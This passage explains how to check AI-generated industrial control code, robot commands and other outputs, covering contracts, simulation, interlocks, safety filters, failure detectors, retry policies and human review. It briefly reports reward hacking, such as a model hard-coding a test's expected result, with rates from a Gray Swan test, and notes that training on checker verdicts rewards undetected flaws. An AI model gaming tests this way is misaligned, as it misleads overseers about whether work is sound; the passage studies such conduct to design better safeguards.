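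A tool translated each unit from a diagram into Python, and the researchers filled in details it had missed. A language model then drafted contracts, which state what must be true before a piece of code runs and what the code guarantees afterwards. In the contract for a simple memory switch, a reset signal turns the output off, a set signal without a reset turns it on, and otherwise the output stays as it was. The researchers corrected and completed the contracts by hand, and a program verifier called Nagini checked them.

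All 13 units eventually passed, but the checks could have missed faults. For one unit, the researchers verified an abstract version of the requirements rather than a model of the diagram. They treated timers only as expired or not expired, so a delay of one second instead of five would go undetected. When a check failed, they examined the counterexample and adjusted the contract or its assumptions. This is reasonable if the contract was wrong, but it can hide a fault in the program.

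The units were also existing industrial code, so the result doesn't measure how often generated programs would pass. Still, it shows that a language model can help with the slow work of writing contracts, as long as someone who understands the brakes reviews them.

### Who writes the properties

As with tests, a model that writes both the program and its properties can make the same mistake in both.

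Kim and colleagues found an example in their tests of Agents4PLC. A gripper had to release a workpiece onto a receiver, and a sensor confirmed when the receiver had it. The model's program wrongly treated this signal as "ready to receive" and waited for it before opening the gripper. The properties contained the same mistake, and the program satisfied them. In the simulated plant, the gripper never opened because the signal could come only after the release.

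The pipeline had written these properties from the requirements alone. Writing the properties separately from the code therefore doesn't prevent the problem when the same model writes both.

Their results also give a rough test of whether such properties can tell good programs from bad ones:

| Model checker's result | Tasks | Runs that completed the task | Runs that broke a safety rule |
|---|---|---|---|
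| Properties verified | 11 | 37 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| At least one property violated | 14 | 49 of 53 | 0 of 53 |
| Only trivially satisfied | 6 | 16 of 26 | 0 of 26 |
| Ran out of time | 69 | 148 of 354 | 85 of 354 |

Programs that violated a property completed the task about as often as programs that passed, roughly 92% of the time. The groups are small and contain different tasks, but blocking programs based on these verdicts would have stopped many that worked. All the safety violations came from programs on which the checker reached no verdict within its two-minute limit. A longer limit may not help much, since 61 of LLM4PLC's 63 unfinished checks still ran out of time when Kim and colleagues gave them five minutes each.

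Tests written by a model have similar problems. Chen and colleagues had models write tests before any code existed, then ran 138 of these test sets on correct reference programs. In 63 sets, at least one test rejected the correct program. Using the tests to choose among candidate programs still raised the share of correct programs by 1.6 percentage points, but requiring a program to pass every test would block too many good ones.

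Human authors make mistakes too. Engineers reviewed the 117 standalone tasks that Tu and colleagues used and found faulty properties or other scoring errors in 43. The faults included wrong numbers, contradictions and properties that could never fail.

An engineer who knows the plant should therefore write, or at least approve, the few properties that prevent accidents. Checking a property against a program with a known fault is a useful test of the property. For example, a property meant to protect the motor should reject the original program above. Kim and colleagues tested their evaluation rules this way with 542 deliberately faulty programs, and every program triggered the intended rule under at least one condition.

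### Simulation and hardware-in-the-loop tests

A correct property can still miss a danger if it covers only the program and not the equipment. Suppose the repaired motor is running forwards and someone is holding down the reverse button. Another system then sends a stop signal that lasts for one 10-millisecond cycle. The program switches off `Forward` in that cycle and switches on `Reverse` in the next, so the two are never on together and the property holds. But a contactor takes time to open, so both contactors could be closed for a moment. A simulation that includes the opening time can reveal this. The repair is to make the program wait until a sensor confirms that the forward contactor has opened before switching on `Reverse`.

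Simulation covers only the situations someone chooses to run. Chang and Khan asked Claude to reconstruct 47 PLC programs from recordings of their inputs and outputs, which could help plants that have lost the original code. Forty-three of the reconstructed programs reproduced their recordings exactly. On inputs chosen to trigger rare behaviour, such as a reset after a fault, the programs were right in only 83% of cycles on average. The accuracy of one pulse generator fell from 100% to 13%.

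For 31 of the programs that had made mistakes, Chang and Khan then gave Claude a second recording that included rare behaviour. Accuracy on new inputs of this kind rose from 80% to 98%. A test plan for a generated program should include rare behaviour from the start, along with simultaneous button presses and failed sensors.

The test also has to check the outputs in every cycle. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, four outputs should have changed from 1111 to 0111, but GPT-4o's program changed them to 0000. A reset two cycles later made the outputs correct again. Checking only the final outputs would have missed 62% of 157 faulty programs, and checking every fifth cycle would have missed 22%.

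A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the program on the real controller and connects it to a simulated plant. It can find faults that a simulation on an ordinary computer may miss:

| Test | What is real | What it can add | What it can still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Only the program | Wrong sequences, fixed waits, equipment that waits forever | Differences in the real controller or plant |
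| Hardware in the loop | The program and controller | The vendor's handling of time, input and output delays, a program too slow for its cycle | Errors in the plant model |
| Supervised start-up | The program, controller and machine | Wiring faults, friction, slow or worn parts | Conditions too rare or dangerous to create |

Published hardware tests of generated PLC code are mostly small demonstrations. Liu and colleagues loaded programs for four tasks, including starting and stopping a motor, onto a control station connected to a simulation. Fakih and colleagues ran a generated program on the warehouse module of a miniature factory. These tests show that generated code can run on such equipment, but they are too few to estimate a failure rate.

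The plant model needs checking as well. Kim and colleagues haven't compared their simulator with measurements from real equipment. It also leaves out contact forces, so a program that passes in the simulator could still make the real machine drop a slippery workpiece.

### Machine-tool code

Computer-controlled mills and lathes follow G-code, a list of tool movements and settings. *GLLM* (2025) describes a system that writes G-code from plain-language instructions and checks both its syntax and its meaning. But *Correct-by-Construction G-Code Generation* (2026) points out that correctly written code for the right shape can still cause a collision if someone has changed the clamps or the size of the raw material. For example, a tool moving 15 millimetres above the table will hit a 20-millimetre clamp if someone adds one in its path.

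The paper therefore calls for a separate check, done without a language model, that the tool will not hit anything. The check needs the positions and sizes of the clamps and material on the machine when the cut starts.

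## Checking commands as they reach a machine

The added clamp changes the machine's state, which is everything about the machine and its surroundings that can vary, such as positions, levels, temperatures and which valves are open. A gate between the model and the machine can measure this state, whereas a check made in advance has to assume it. The gate has to measure the state when a language model sends commands while the machine is running.

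### Two permitted commands and a nearly empty tank

Suppose a tank holds 200 litres and drains at 50 litres a minute, and its heater needs at least 100 litres to run safely. The plant's rules allow draining only while the heater is off, and heating only while the tank holds at least that much. A model sends "drain for three minutes" and then "heater on". A gate that checks each command on arrival passes both, because the heater is off and the tank still holds enough. Three minutes later, the heater comes on with only 50 litres in the tank, which is below the safe level.

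Measuring the level again just before the heater starts would catch this, but only if the model waits for the drain to finish. If "heater on" arrives one minute into the drain, the tank still holds 150 litres and the command passes. A minute later the level falls below 100 litres with the heater running. The checker therefore has to track the commands that are still in progress:

1. Read the sensors and list every command that is still running.
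2. Predict how the state will change if the new command joins them.
3. Compare the whole prediction with the limits, because a sequence can end safely after passing through a dangerous state.
4. Release or block the command, and correct the prediction at the next sensor reading.

Some of the state consists of past events, which no sensor can measure. A bowl that has touched raw chicken may look the same as a clean one. *SafeManip* (Huang, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) gives ten safety rules for kitchen robots, most of which depend on the order of events. Under one rule, after contact with raw food, the robot must sanitise whatever touched the food before any contact with clean objects. A small program tracks each rule by moving between states such as "clean" and "contaminated" as events occur.

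In tests of seven robot models on 90 simulated tasks, runs that completed the task still broke rules. On plating tasks, successful runs had about 0.10 violations per opportunity to break a rule, compared with about 0.06 for all runs. The monitors had exact object positions from the simulator, whereas in a real kitchen they would have only cameras and other sensors. *MANIGUARD* (2026) points out that recent safety tests built on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated robot tasks, mainly check single states, so they have limited ability to check rules about the order of events.

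### Robots without a safety filter

Language models still often fail at writing code to control robots. In November 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had nine of them write code for a simulated humanoid robot, while a separate controller kept it balanced. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best on this benchmark, called AA-Robotics-Sim v0.1, succeeding in 61 of 100 attempts, according to Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*.

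All nine models steered the robot around packages in a warehouse without moving any, but none got laundry into a washing machine. In a separate experiment, seven of the nine, including Astra, broke a dish at least once even though the prompt had warned them it was fragile.

Models do worse on longer jobs. In Robots' Last Exam, another test from November 2026, the best model completed 46 of 80 short tasks. None of the nine models completed any of the 16 full workflows with a simulated robot body, according to the Vietnamese news report *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot làm trọn vẹn công việc*. If every step succeeded 46 times in 80 and the steps were independent, a five-step job would succeed about 6% of the time.

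Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page reports that models mostly fail when they control a robot's joints directly, but can complete real tasks when they supervise a pretrained controller. A command to such a controller, such as "walk to the shelf", doesn't contain a path, so a gate that receives only the command can't check for collisions. That check has to come after the controller has turned the command into movements.

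Four kinds of safeguard can act on commands at run time, and a plant can combine them:

| Method | What happens to an unsafe command | What the method depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits and interlocks | The equipment refuses it | A working sensor and a limit that someone thought to set |
| Simulation | The gate rejects the sequence before the machine moves | An accurate model of the plant |
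| Simplex architecture | A simple controller takes over | A simple controller that can always recover |
| Safety filter | The filter replaces it with the nearest safe command | An accurate model and enough time in every cycle |

### Fixed limits and interlocks

A fixed limit is the allowed range for a value, such as a pump speed between 0 and 1,500 revolutions per minute. The gate rejects any command outside that range. Limits can also apply to how fast a value changes.

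An interlock is a condition that the equipment always enforces, whatever commands it receives. In the tank, a float switch can cut the heater's power whenever the level is too low. This prevents both versions of the accident without tracking commands, because the switch responds to the level itself. If current can reach the heater only through the closed switch, a broken wire also turns the heater off.

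The switch needs a margin. If the heater stays dangerously hot for 30 seconds after losing power, another 25 litres can drain away in that time, so the switch has to act at 125 litres.

Engineers can rate an interlock against the failure-rate bands described earlier, because it has few parts and they can test each one. They must also make sure the language model can't change it, because a model that can reprogram a controller can change the limits stored there. An interlock written in software can itself contain a fault, as in the reversible motor example.

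An interlock covers only the hazards that someone foresaw, and it can't indicate what the model should do instead. A useful gate returns the reason it blocked a command, such as "level 90 litres, heater needs 125", so that the model can fill the tank before trying again.

### Simulating the sequence first

A simulation can reject a bad sequence before the first command runs:

1. Copy the machine's current state into a model of the plant.
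2. Run the whole sequence on the model and check every limit along the way.
3. Repeat with pessimistic values for anything uncertain.
4. Send the sequence only if every run passes.
5. Compare the real state with the prediction as the sequence runs, and switch to a safe fallback if they drift apart.

The third step matters most near a limit. Suppose the model generates a sequence with 1.9 minutes of draining before the heater comes on. At 50 litres a minute, 105 litres remain and the sequence passes. If the drain sometimes runs at 55 litres a minute, only 95.5 litres remain, and the gate should block the sequence.

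*SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) applies a simple geometric check to a coding agent, a language model that controls a robot by writing and running programs. Each task includes an obstacle that the robot must not touch. The agent proposes a route as a series of points, and a separate program rejects the route if the gripper would pass within 12 centimetres of the obstacle or less than 5 centimetres above it. The agent must then propose another. The system also chooses which side to grasp an object from when the obstacle is next to it.

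Each row of results for GPT-6 Astra is based on 320 simulated attempts. An obstacle counts as touched if it moves by more than a millimetre.

| Version | Completed the task | Left the obstacle alone | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 34.4% | 62.5% | 30.9% |
| With stored skills | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With skills and route checks | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| With skills, route checks and safer grasps | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

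The prompt forbade contact with the obstacle in every version, but the agent often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning before hitting it. Stored skills made the agent more capable but less safe, because it had learned them in scenes without obstacles and replayed them unchanged.

The check has to run again whenever the robot picks something up, because a route that is clear for an empty gripper may not be clear for one holding a wine bottle. Even the full system moved the obstacle in 8% of attempts, partly because it worked from approximate measurements of the scene. In 40 trials on a real arm, the same approach with the older GPT-5.5 raised the share of attempts that left the obstacles alone from 45% to 82.5%.

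A plant without a physical model could train a predictive model instead. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that predicts the outcome of a proposed action and estimates the risk of failure before the robot moves. A learned predictor can hallucinate, as world models do, so passing its check is weaker evidence that an action is safe than a calculation from known dimensions.

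### A simple controller in reserve

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex architecture in the 1990s, partly so that engineers could upgrade control software on a running system without having to trust the new version. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but might fail, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a decision rule that chooses between them. In every cycle:

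1. The decision rule reads the state.
2. It works out whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the worst command that the complex controller might send in this cycle.
3. If so, the complex controller's command goes through. Otherwise the simple controller takes over.
4. The complex controller gets control back only when the state is well inside the safe region, so that the two don't keep alternating.

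Suppose a language model runs the tank with the heater on, and the simple controller just closes the drain. The valve takes 12 seconds to close, and up to 10 litres can escape in that time. If the rule runs once a second, almost another litre can drain before it acts, and the level sensor may be wrong by 5 litres. The simple controller therefore has to take over when the reading is about 116 litres to keep the level from falling below 100.

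No mistake by the language model can then empty the tank, as long as the simple controller, the decision rule and the measurements they rely on are correct. These are often small enough to verify completely with model checking.

The difficulty is finding a simple controller that can recover from any state the complex one might leave the machine in. Closing a drain is easy, but a robot carrying hot oil through a crowded kitchen may have no simple action that is always safe, so the complex controller would have to avoid such situations.

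### Filters that change a command as little as possible

A safety filter can find the safe command closest to the one the model proposed, instead of accepting that command unchanged or replacing the controller.

Suppose the tank's capacity is 300 litres, so with 200 litres in it there are 100 litres of headroom. A rule allows each command to use at most 20% of the remaining headroom. The model proposes an inflow of 50 litres, and the filter cuts it to 20. The next steps might go like this:

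| Step | Headroom (litres) | Proposed inflow | Released inflow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 50 | 20 |
| 2 | 80 | 50 | 16 |
| 3 | 64 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 54 | 50 | 10.8 |

The command in step 3 was already safe, so the filter did not change it. At least 80% of the previous headroom remains after each step, so the tank can keep getting closer to full but never overflow.

Engineers call a function that measures this kind of headroom a control barrier function. If *h* is the headroom now and *h*′ the headroom after the command, the filter solves:

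choose the *u* closest to the proposed command, such that *h*′ ≥ (1 − *γ*)*h*

Here *γ* is 0.2. A smaller value makes the filter intervene earlier and more gently. For a robot arm, *h* can be the distance to an obstacle and *u* can be six numbers for movement and rotation. A computer can solve the problem in milliseconds, which is why *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) describes these functions as fast and minimally invasive.

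The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter models the plant. Suppose a leaking valve adds an extra 5 litres at every step and the filter doesn't account for it. If the AI always commands as much inflow as possible, the headroom falls from 100 litres to 75, then 55, 39 and so on, and the tank overflows at the eighth step.

The designer can subtract the leak from the allowance, but when headroom is less than 25 litres, the leak alone uses more than 20% of it, so even zero inflow breaks the rule. The filter then needs another action, such as opening the drain.

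### Robot filters in tests

Robot researchers mostly apply these filters to vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. *VLSA* (2025) introduced a filter called AEGIS that finds the most dangerous obstacle in the camera images, corrects movements that head towards it, and leaves all other movements unchanged.

*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) extends AEGIS, which protects only the end of the arm. A forearm can also knock over a glass, so the newer filter covers the gripper, wrist and forearm with five egg-shaped volumes. It tracks the hazard as it moves and keeps these volumes away from a similar one around it.

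In simulation, the filter reduced the share of attempts in which the robot disturbed the hazard from 65.6% to 27.3%, and raised the share in which it completed the task without doing so from 29.4% to 50.4%. On a real arm, the robot touched the hazard in 3 of 16 attempts with the filter and 11 of 16 without it, but it completed slightly fewer tasks with the filter (11) than without it (13).

The reduction from 66% to 27% is large, but 27% is still too high for a robot working near a person. Better cameras would prevent only some of the remaining failures. In the test with the longest one-way hazard movement, the robot disturbed the hazard in 22.4% of attempts, and in 18.4% when the filter received the hazard's exact shape and position. The elbow and upper arm had no protection, and the filter only approximated how the other parts of the arm would move. In six of 624 attempts, the system misidentified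 the hazard and guarded the wrong object.

Filters can also leave a robot stuck. In Agarwal's tests with stationary hazards, the share of attempts that avoided the hazard but failed the task rose from 1.5% to 21.9% when the filter covered the whole lower arm. Xu and colleagues explain that a filter can block a movement but can't provide a different route. In their comparison, a VLA model with AEGIS succeeded 46.3% of the time on the tasks with two goals, while the same kind of model without AEGIS succeeded 54.3% of the time.

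One partial remedy is to filter several movements together. VLA models usually produce movements in batches, and *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) describes a filter that adjusts the whole batch so that the arm can go around a bottle.

A safety score that changes gradually as danger gets closer may help too. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes a filter that kept a robot from spilling a bag's contents but also stopped it from lifting the bag. Many such filters learn from examples labelled only "safe" or "unsafe", so their scores don't show which of two safe actions is closer to danger until the last moment.

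### When stopping is dangerous

A gate that blocks text can leave the screen blank, but a machine still does something after a gate blocks a command, and what it does may be worse than what the command would have done.

Suppose the model opens an inlet that adds 50 litres a minute to a tank with room for 100 more litres. It then sends a command to close the inlet, but with the wrong valve number. The gate correctly blocks the command, so the inlet stays open and the tank overflows two minutes after the inlet opened. A safer gate would accept "open for one minute" but never a plain "open", and the controller would close the valve itself when the time ran out.

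The right fallback depends on the process and on its current state:

| Machine | What happens if commands stop | Safer fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Empty conveyor belt | It stops | None needed |
| Tank with its inlet open | It overflows | Close the inlet |
| Reactor whose contents give off heat | It gets hotter | Stop the feed and keep cooling |
| Arm holding a heavy part | It may drop the part if it loses power | Hold position under power, then lower the part |
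| Drone in flight | It drifts or falls | Hover, then land |

The designer also has to compare the time until danger with the time the fallback needs. Suppose a reactor is at 80 °C, becomes dangerous at 100 °C, and heats by 2 °C a minute without cooling. An operator then has ten minutes to respond. If the reactor heats by 20 °C a minute, the operator has one minute, and the fallback should start automatically.

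A filter needs a fallback for when it can't find a safe command. When Agarwal's filter finds none, it logs the failure and sends the robot the model's original command. Microsoft's cloud similarly lets the model's output through unfiltered when its content filter is offline. This fallback is acceptable in an experiment with a bottle and a box, but in a plant it would remove the protection when the danger is greatest.

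### Finishing within the control cycle

A check can prevent a movement only if it finishes before the machine moves. Agarwal's robot receives a new command every 50 milliseconds. An arm moving at half a metre a second travels 2.5 centimetres in that time, and 50 centimetres during a check that takes one second.

The filter took 2.2 milliseconds or less in 99% of cycles, which fits easily within a control cycle. At 20 cycles a second, though, it would take longer than 2.2 milliseconds in 720 of the 72,000 cycles each hour. The designer therefore needs to know the longest time the filter can take, and needs a rule that blocks the command and starts the fallback when a verdict is late.

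Averages can hide delays in the model as well. Agarwal's system, including the filter and tracking, needed about 20 milliseconds of computing per cycle on average, but its VLA model took 177 milliseconds to produce each batch of ten movements. If the robot waits for each batch, it pauses for over three cycles.

A language model is usually too slow to check each movement. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes a common solution with two loops. The fast loop runs barrier functions, while the slow loop uses language models to make about one check a second. The language models can also turn written safety rules into formal conditions. The slow loop handles tasks such as recognising that a glass is fragile, then passes the glass's position to the fast loop.

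Large models are slow at choosing movements too. GPT-6 Astra has to pause for seconds at a time before its next movement, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Laurente-Ticong reports that letting the model adjust the robot's speed and send several commands per response cut the median time to stand up three bottles from 16.6 minutes to 4, and raised success from 5 of 10 attempts to all 10. But the model then sees less of what happens between commands, so it is more important for the gate to track the state.

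### Predicting a robot's failure

Distance rules don't cover a weak grip or a robot that has stopped making progress. A failure detector tries to recognise such problems from the signals a robot model produces as it works.

*Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a small network trained to read a VLA model's internal activity at each step and score the risk of failure. The robot can pause if the score crosses a threshold. The researchers trained the network only on the moments before each failure, because a network that also sees the aftermath might learn to recognise a bowl that has already dropped instead of one that is about to fall. The network takes 0.12 milliseconds per step on a graphics processor.

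The detector's score is the share of failures it caught in time, averaged over false alarm rates from 0 to 40%. Random alarms would score 20% at most. In the largest simulated test, the detector scored 67% to 68% on familiar tasks and 39% to 47% on new ones. On a real robot, it scored 48% on familiar tasks and 26% on new ones, which is little better than chance.

The method sets the threshold to limit both false alarms and failures it doesn't flag in advance. If the calibration data can't support both limits, it returns no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 test runs, depending on the limits. When it did return one, both limits always held on familiar tasks. On new tasks, which break the assumption that calibration and live data are alike, the false alarm limit held in 40% to 86% of those runs. With older methods, it held in at most 21%.

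As with other checkers, most alarms can be false when failures are rare. If 5% of a robot's attempts fail, and a detector catches 80% of failures but also flags 20% of successful attempts, only 17% of its alarms are correct. Such a detector is better for slowing the robot down or requesting a second check than for triggering an emergency stop.

### The December 2025 guidance

*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is joint guidance from nine agencies in seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and Australia's cyber security centre. Operational technology (OT) means the computers and devices that monitor or control physical equipment.

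The guidance warns that AI can hallucinate and may be too unreliable to make critical industrial decisions on its own. It concludes that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments".

This wording allows a language model to propose commands, as long as something else decides whether they are safe. It is a strong reason not to use a second language model as the last check before a valve opens. A model could still help earlier, for example by drafting rules for engineers to review.

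**Human intervention points.** The agencies advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment without a person involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices. Where AI changes the control logic while the plant runs, they recommend points where a person can step in. A safety threshold, a reading from a different sensor or a change in the plant's state could trigger one. In the tank example, the gate might hold any command that would take the level below 130 litres until a person approves it. This works only if the process can tolerate the delay.

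**Reverting to conventional automation.** Operators should set thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, for example when the AI's outputs fall below performance or safety requirements. The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return any process using AI to traditional automation or manual control. It gives no numerical thresholds, so each plant has to set its own. A plant might switch back after three blocked commands in an hour, or whenever a check misses its deadline.

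The guidance is voluntary. It warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the skills to run equipment by hand, so a plant whose fallback is manual control has to keep its operators in practice.

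## What to do with an output that fails

When a gate rejects an output, someone or something is still waiting for a result. The gate can respond in six ways, and a designer can combine them, for example by allowing one repair and then calling a person.

| Response | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Block it and give the reason | Commands to machines, code that could do serious damage | The user gets nothing, or a process carries on unattended |
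| Show it with a warning | Code or drafts that the reader can check | The reader ignores the warning |
| Remove the faulty part | Separate claims in a text, the last seconds of a clip | The rest depends on the missing part |
| Repair it from the checker's report | Code with a failed test, a video with a named defect | The repair satisfies the checker and leaves the flaw |
| Generate again | Sketches and other cheap outputs | A flawed output eventually passes |
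| Send it to a person | Costly decisions that can wait | Delay, and flaws that the person misses |

A warning works best when it points to something the reader can verify, such as "line 14 calls a function that doesn't exist". Warnings on convincing videos work badly because the videos can influence people even when they know they are fake.

Removing the failed part of an output is safe only if the rest doesn't depend on it. If a clip of a hotel room goes wrong in its last two seconds, the gate can cut them. But suppose a control sequence is meant to open an outlet valve and then start a pump, and the first command names a valve that doesn't exist. Deleting only that command would leave the pump running against a closed outlet. The gate should reject the whole sequence and, if the plant is already running, start the safe fallback.

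### Retrying until something passes

Generating again is the simplest response, but it can raise the flawed share. Suppose a gate receives 1,000 requests, 800 easy and 200 hard. The model gets 10% of its attempts wrong on easy requests and 90% on hard ones. The checker passes 20% of flawed outputs and 90% of sound ones. After one attempt at each request, the results are:

| Requests | Flawed outputs | Flawed and released | Sound outputs | Sound and released |
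|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 easy | 80 | 16 | 720 | 648 |
| 200 hard | 180 | 36 | 20 | 18 |
| Total | 260 | 52 | 740 | 666 |

The gate releases 718 outputs, and 52 of them (7.2%) are flawed.

Now suppose the gate retries every failure until something passes. Each attempt at an easy request has a 2% chance of releasing a flawed output (10% × 20%) and an 81% chance of releasing a sound one (90% × 90%). One or the other eventually happens, so 2/83 of the easy requests, or 2.4%, end in a flawed output. For each attempt at a hard request, the chances are 18% and 9%, so two thirds of the hard requests end in a flawed output. That makes about 19 flawed outputs from the easy requests and 133 from the hard ones. All 1,000 requests now get an output, and 15.3% of them are flawed.

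Outputs released on later attempts are more often flawed because more of the remaining requests are hard, not because the attempts themselves get worse. Most easy requests pass on the first attempt. Hard requests are 20% of the total but 52% of those that need a second attempt and 82% of those that need a third. Of the outputs released on the second attempt, 19% are flawed, compared with 41% of those released on the third.

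Real requests are rarely equally hard. If they were, retries would not change the share of outputs that are flawed. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives an example using 128 mathematics problems, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a 2024 model, solved 27% of the time on average. If the problems had been equally hard, ten tries would have solved 96% of them at least once. The actual figure was 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems.

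### Retry caps and second checks

A designer can limit the number of attempts, add a second check, or do both. For this table, we assume that the second checker has the same error rates as the first and that their errors are independent.

| Policy, per 1,000 requests | Sound outputs released | Flawed outputs released | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 666 | 52 | 7.2% |
| Up to two attempts | 789 | 81 | 9.3% |
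| Up to three attempts | 818 | 101 | 11.0% |
| Retry until one passes | 847 | 153 | 15.3% |
| Up to two attempts, second check on the second | 777 | 58 | 6.9% |
| Retry until one passes both checks | 934 | 66 | 6.6% |

The second attempt adds 123 sound outputs and 29 flawed ones. It is worthwhile only if the harm from a flawed output is less than about four times the benefit of a sound one. For the third attempt, the limit is about 1.4 times.

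Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a similar pattern in real programming problems. They used a basic set of tests as the checker and a more thorough set to find the programs it had wrongly passed. When a flawed program did four times as much harm as a correct one did good, the best limit for all four models was five attempts or fewer. When the harm was great enough, it was best to make no attempts. The models are old, and for some of them the share of false passes rose only slowly, so designers have to measure the effect on current models.

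Using the second check only on retries releases more sound outputs than a single attempt and still lowers the flawed share. The last policy does even better but takes more computation, with about 2.8 attempts per request instead of 1.7.

Both results depend on the second checker catching what the first one missed. If it passes 60% of the flawed outputs that fooled the first checker, instead of 20%, the flawed share under the last policy is 12.7%. That much overlap is plausible. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to mathematics problems and found that a third of them fooled at least six of eight language-model judges. Replacing a single judgement with a majority vote of nine raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 51% to 53%, though the same change cut that share by a quarter on a set of hard science questions.

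Asking the same judge again is a poor second check unless a test shows that it helps. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) makes the related point that repeated agreement does not show that a learned judge is sound. A different kind of check, such as running the code, is more likely to catch errors the judge missed.

A stricter check also needs retries to make up for the good outputs it blocks. In Iyengar's test on software repairs, one attempt with no check solved 32.5% of the tasks. Blocking the patches that a judging model scored below 0.5 reduced this to 25.1%, because some of the blocked patches were correct. Withheld patches and wrong patches count equally as failures in these figures, so the strict check may still be the right choice when a wrong patch is much worse than no patch.

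### Repairing a named defect

A blind retry discards everything the checker found out. Directed repair uses it to change the next attempt. HALLELUAI, Expedia's gate for hotel and travel videos, works this way. Sakpal and colleagues describe the loop:

1. The checker reports which test failed, how badly and why.
2. A planning agent matches the defect to a correction.
3. The system generates a new clip with that correction.
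4. The checker examines the new clip from the beginning.
5. The loop ends when a clip passes, when the time or computing budget runs out, or when a persistent problem goes to a person.

If the camera moves too fast, the agent can reduce the motion or narrow the camera's range. If objects are deformed around something half hidden in the photograph, it can choose another photograph. If one video model keeps making the same mistake, it can switch to another. The agent tries small, easy changes first and makes larger ones when a defect is severe or keeps coming back.

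Experts accepted nearly all the clips this loop produced, but Sakpal and colleagues didn't compare the loop with the same number of blind retries, so some of its success may come from having more attempts.

The evidence for code is better. In SemaPLC, the system for writing industrial control programs, compiler errors and test results each brought the programs' outputs closer to the reference. The useful reports were specific. The model gets far more information from "Output is 2500 when flow is low, should be 500" than from "test failed".

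Feedback can also make an output worse, as Kadam found with security warnings, so every repaired output has to go through all the checks again, including those the first version passed.

A model can also pass a failed check without fixing the problem, which is called reward hacking. For example, if a test expects three orders for a customer called Smith, the model could write a function that returns those three orders whenever the name is Smith. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* reports rates of reward hacking from a test by Gray Swan, a security startup. The rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra across 25 scenarios and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, and several other companies' models had rates above 10%. Rates in ordinary use may differ because the test looked for this behaviour, but a repair loop gives a model many opportunities for it. A sensible precaution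 is to keep some tests out of the repair reports and use them only for the final decision.

### People as the last check

Sending failed outputs to a human reviewer can also raise the share of released outputs that are flawed. In the example, the gate has withheld 282 outputs after one attempt, and 208 of them are flawed. A reviewer who catches 80% of the flawed outputs and approves 95% of the sound ones would release another 42 flawed outputs and 70 sound ones, raising the overall flawed share from 7.2% to 11.3%. The reviewer would have to catch more than 97% of the flawed outputs to keep it at 7.2%.

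Most of what the reviewer sees is flawed, so a reviewer who can correct an output or write a new one is much more useful than one who can only approve or reject it. But at eight minutes each, 282 reviews take about 38 hours, roughly one person's working week.

The reviewer could instead examine the 718 outputs that passed. Catching half of the 52 flawed ones would cut the flawed share to 3.8%. But this takes two and a half times as many reviews, and 93% of the outputs are sound, so it is easy to stop looking carefully. People may also trust an output because a machine has already approved it (automation bias). If reviewers caught only a tenth of the flaws for this reason, the flawed share would still be 6.6%.

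Nobody seems to know how strong automation bias is among people who review AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a questionnaire study of AI-written pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code), lists this bias and fatigue among the effects that still need controlled and field studies.

A related question is whether an AI-written review helps a human reviewer. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites a controlled experiment in which expert developers given such reviews found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI's comments had drawn their attention to particular places in the code. The paper also cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at a company, where developers acted on many of the automated comments but requests took longer to close.

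These results are a reason to let reviewers form their own opinion before they see the checker's. But human review can still be useful. In METR's study, maintainers rejected many patches that had passed automated tests.

The amount of review and repair work also seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Senior engineers are spending their week cleaning up AI-generated code* describes a survey by New Relic, which sells monitoring software, of leaders at US technology companies. Engineers who keep systems running reportedly spend up to a third of their week sorting out and rewriting AI-generated code that reached production unchecked. Most teams said they often release AI-generated code without reading every line.

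The leaders also rated AI-generated code as better than their own staff's, although production incidents had increased over the past year. That could be automation bias, but companies may also have more incidents because they release more code. Nearly all the leaders called monitoring essential for AI-generated code. New Relic sells monitoring software, so the figures need independent confirmation.

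If outputs arrive for review faster than people can check them properly, the gate should block or delay the excess. Otherwise reviewers will probably spend less time on each output, and the gate's records will still show that a person approved it.

### Training on the checker's verdicts

A gate produces thousands of verdicts, and a company might want to train its model on them. In reinforcement learning, the model receives a reward when its output passes, which makes similar outputs more likely in future. This can reduce real flaws, but it also rewards outputs whose flaws the checker misses.

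Suppose that before training, 60% of outputs are sound and pass, and 10% are flawed and pass. After training, the figures are 55% and 30%. Fewer sound outputs now pass, and the flawed share of released outputs has risen from 14% to 35%, but the training appears to have worked because the pass rate has risen from 70% to 85%.

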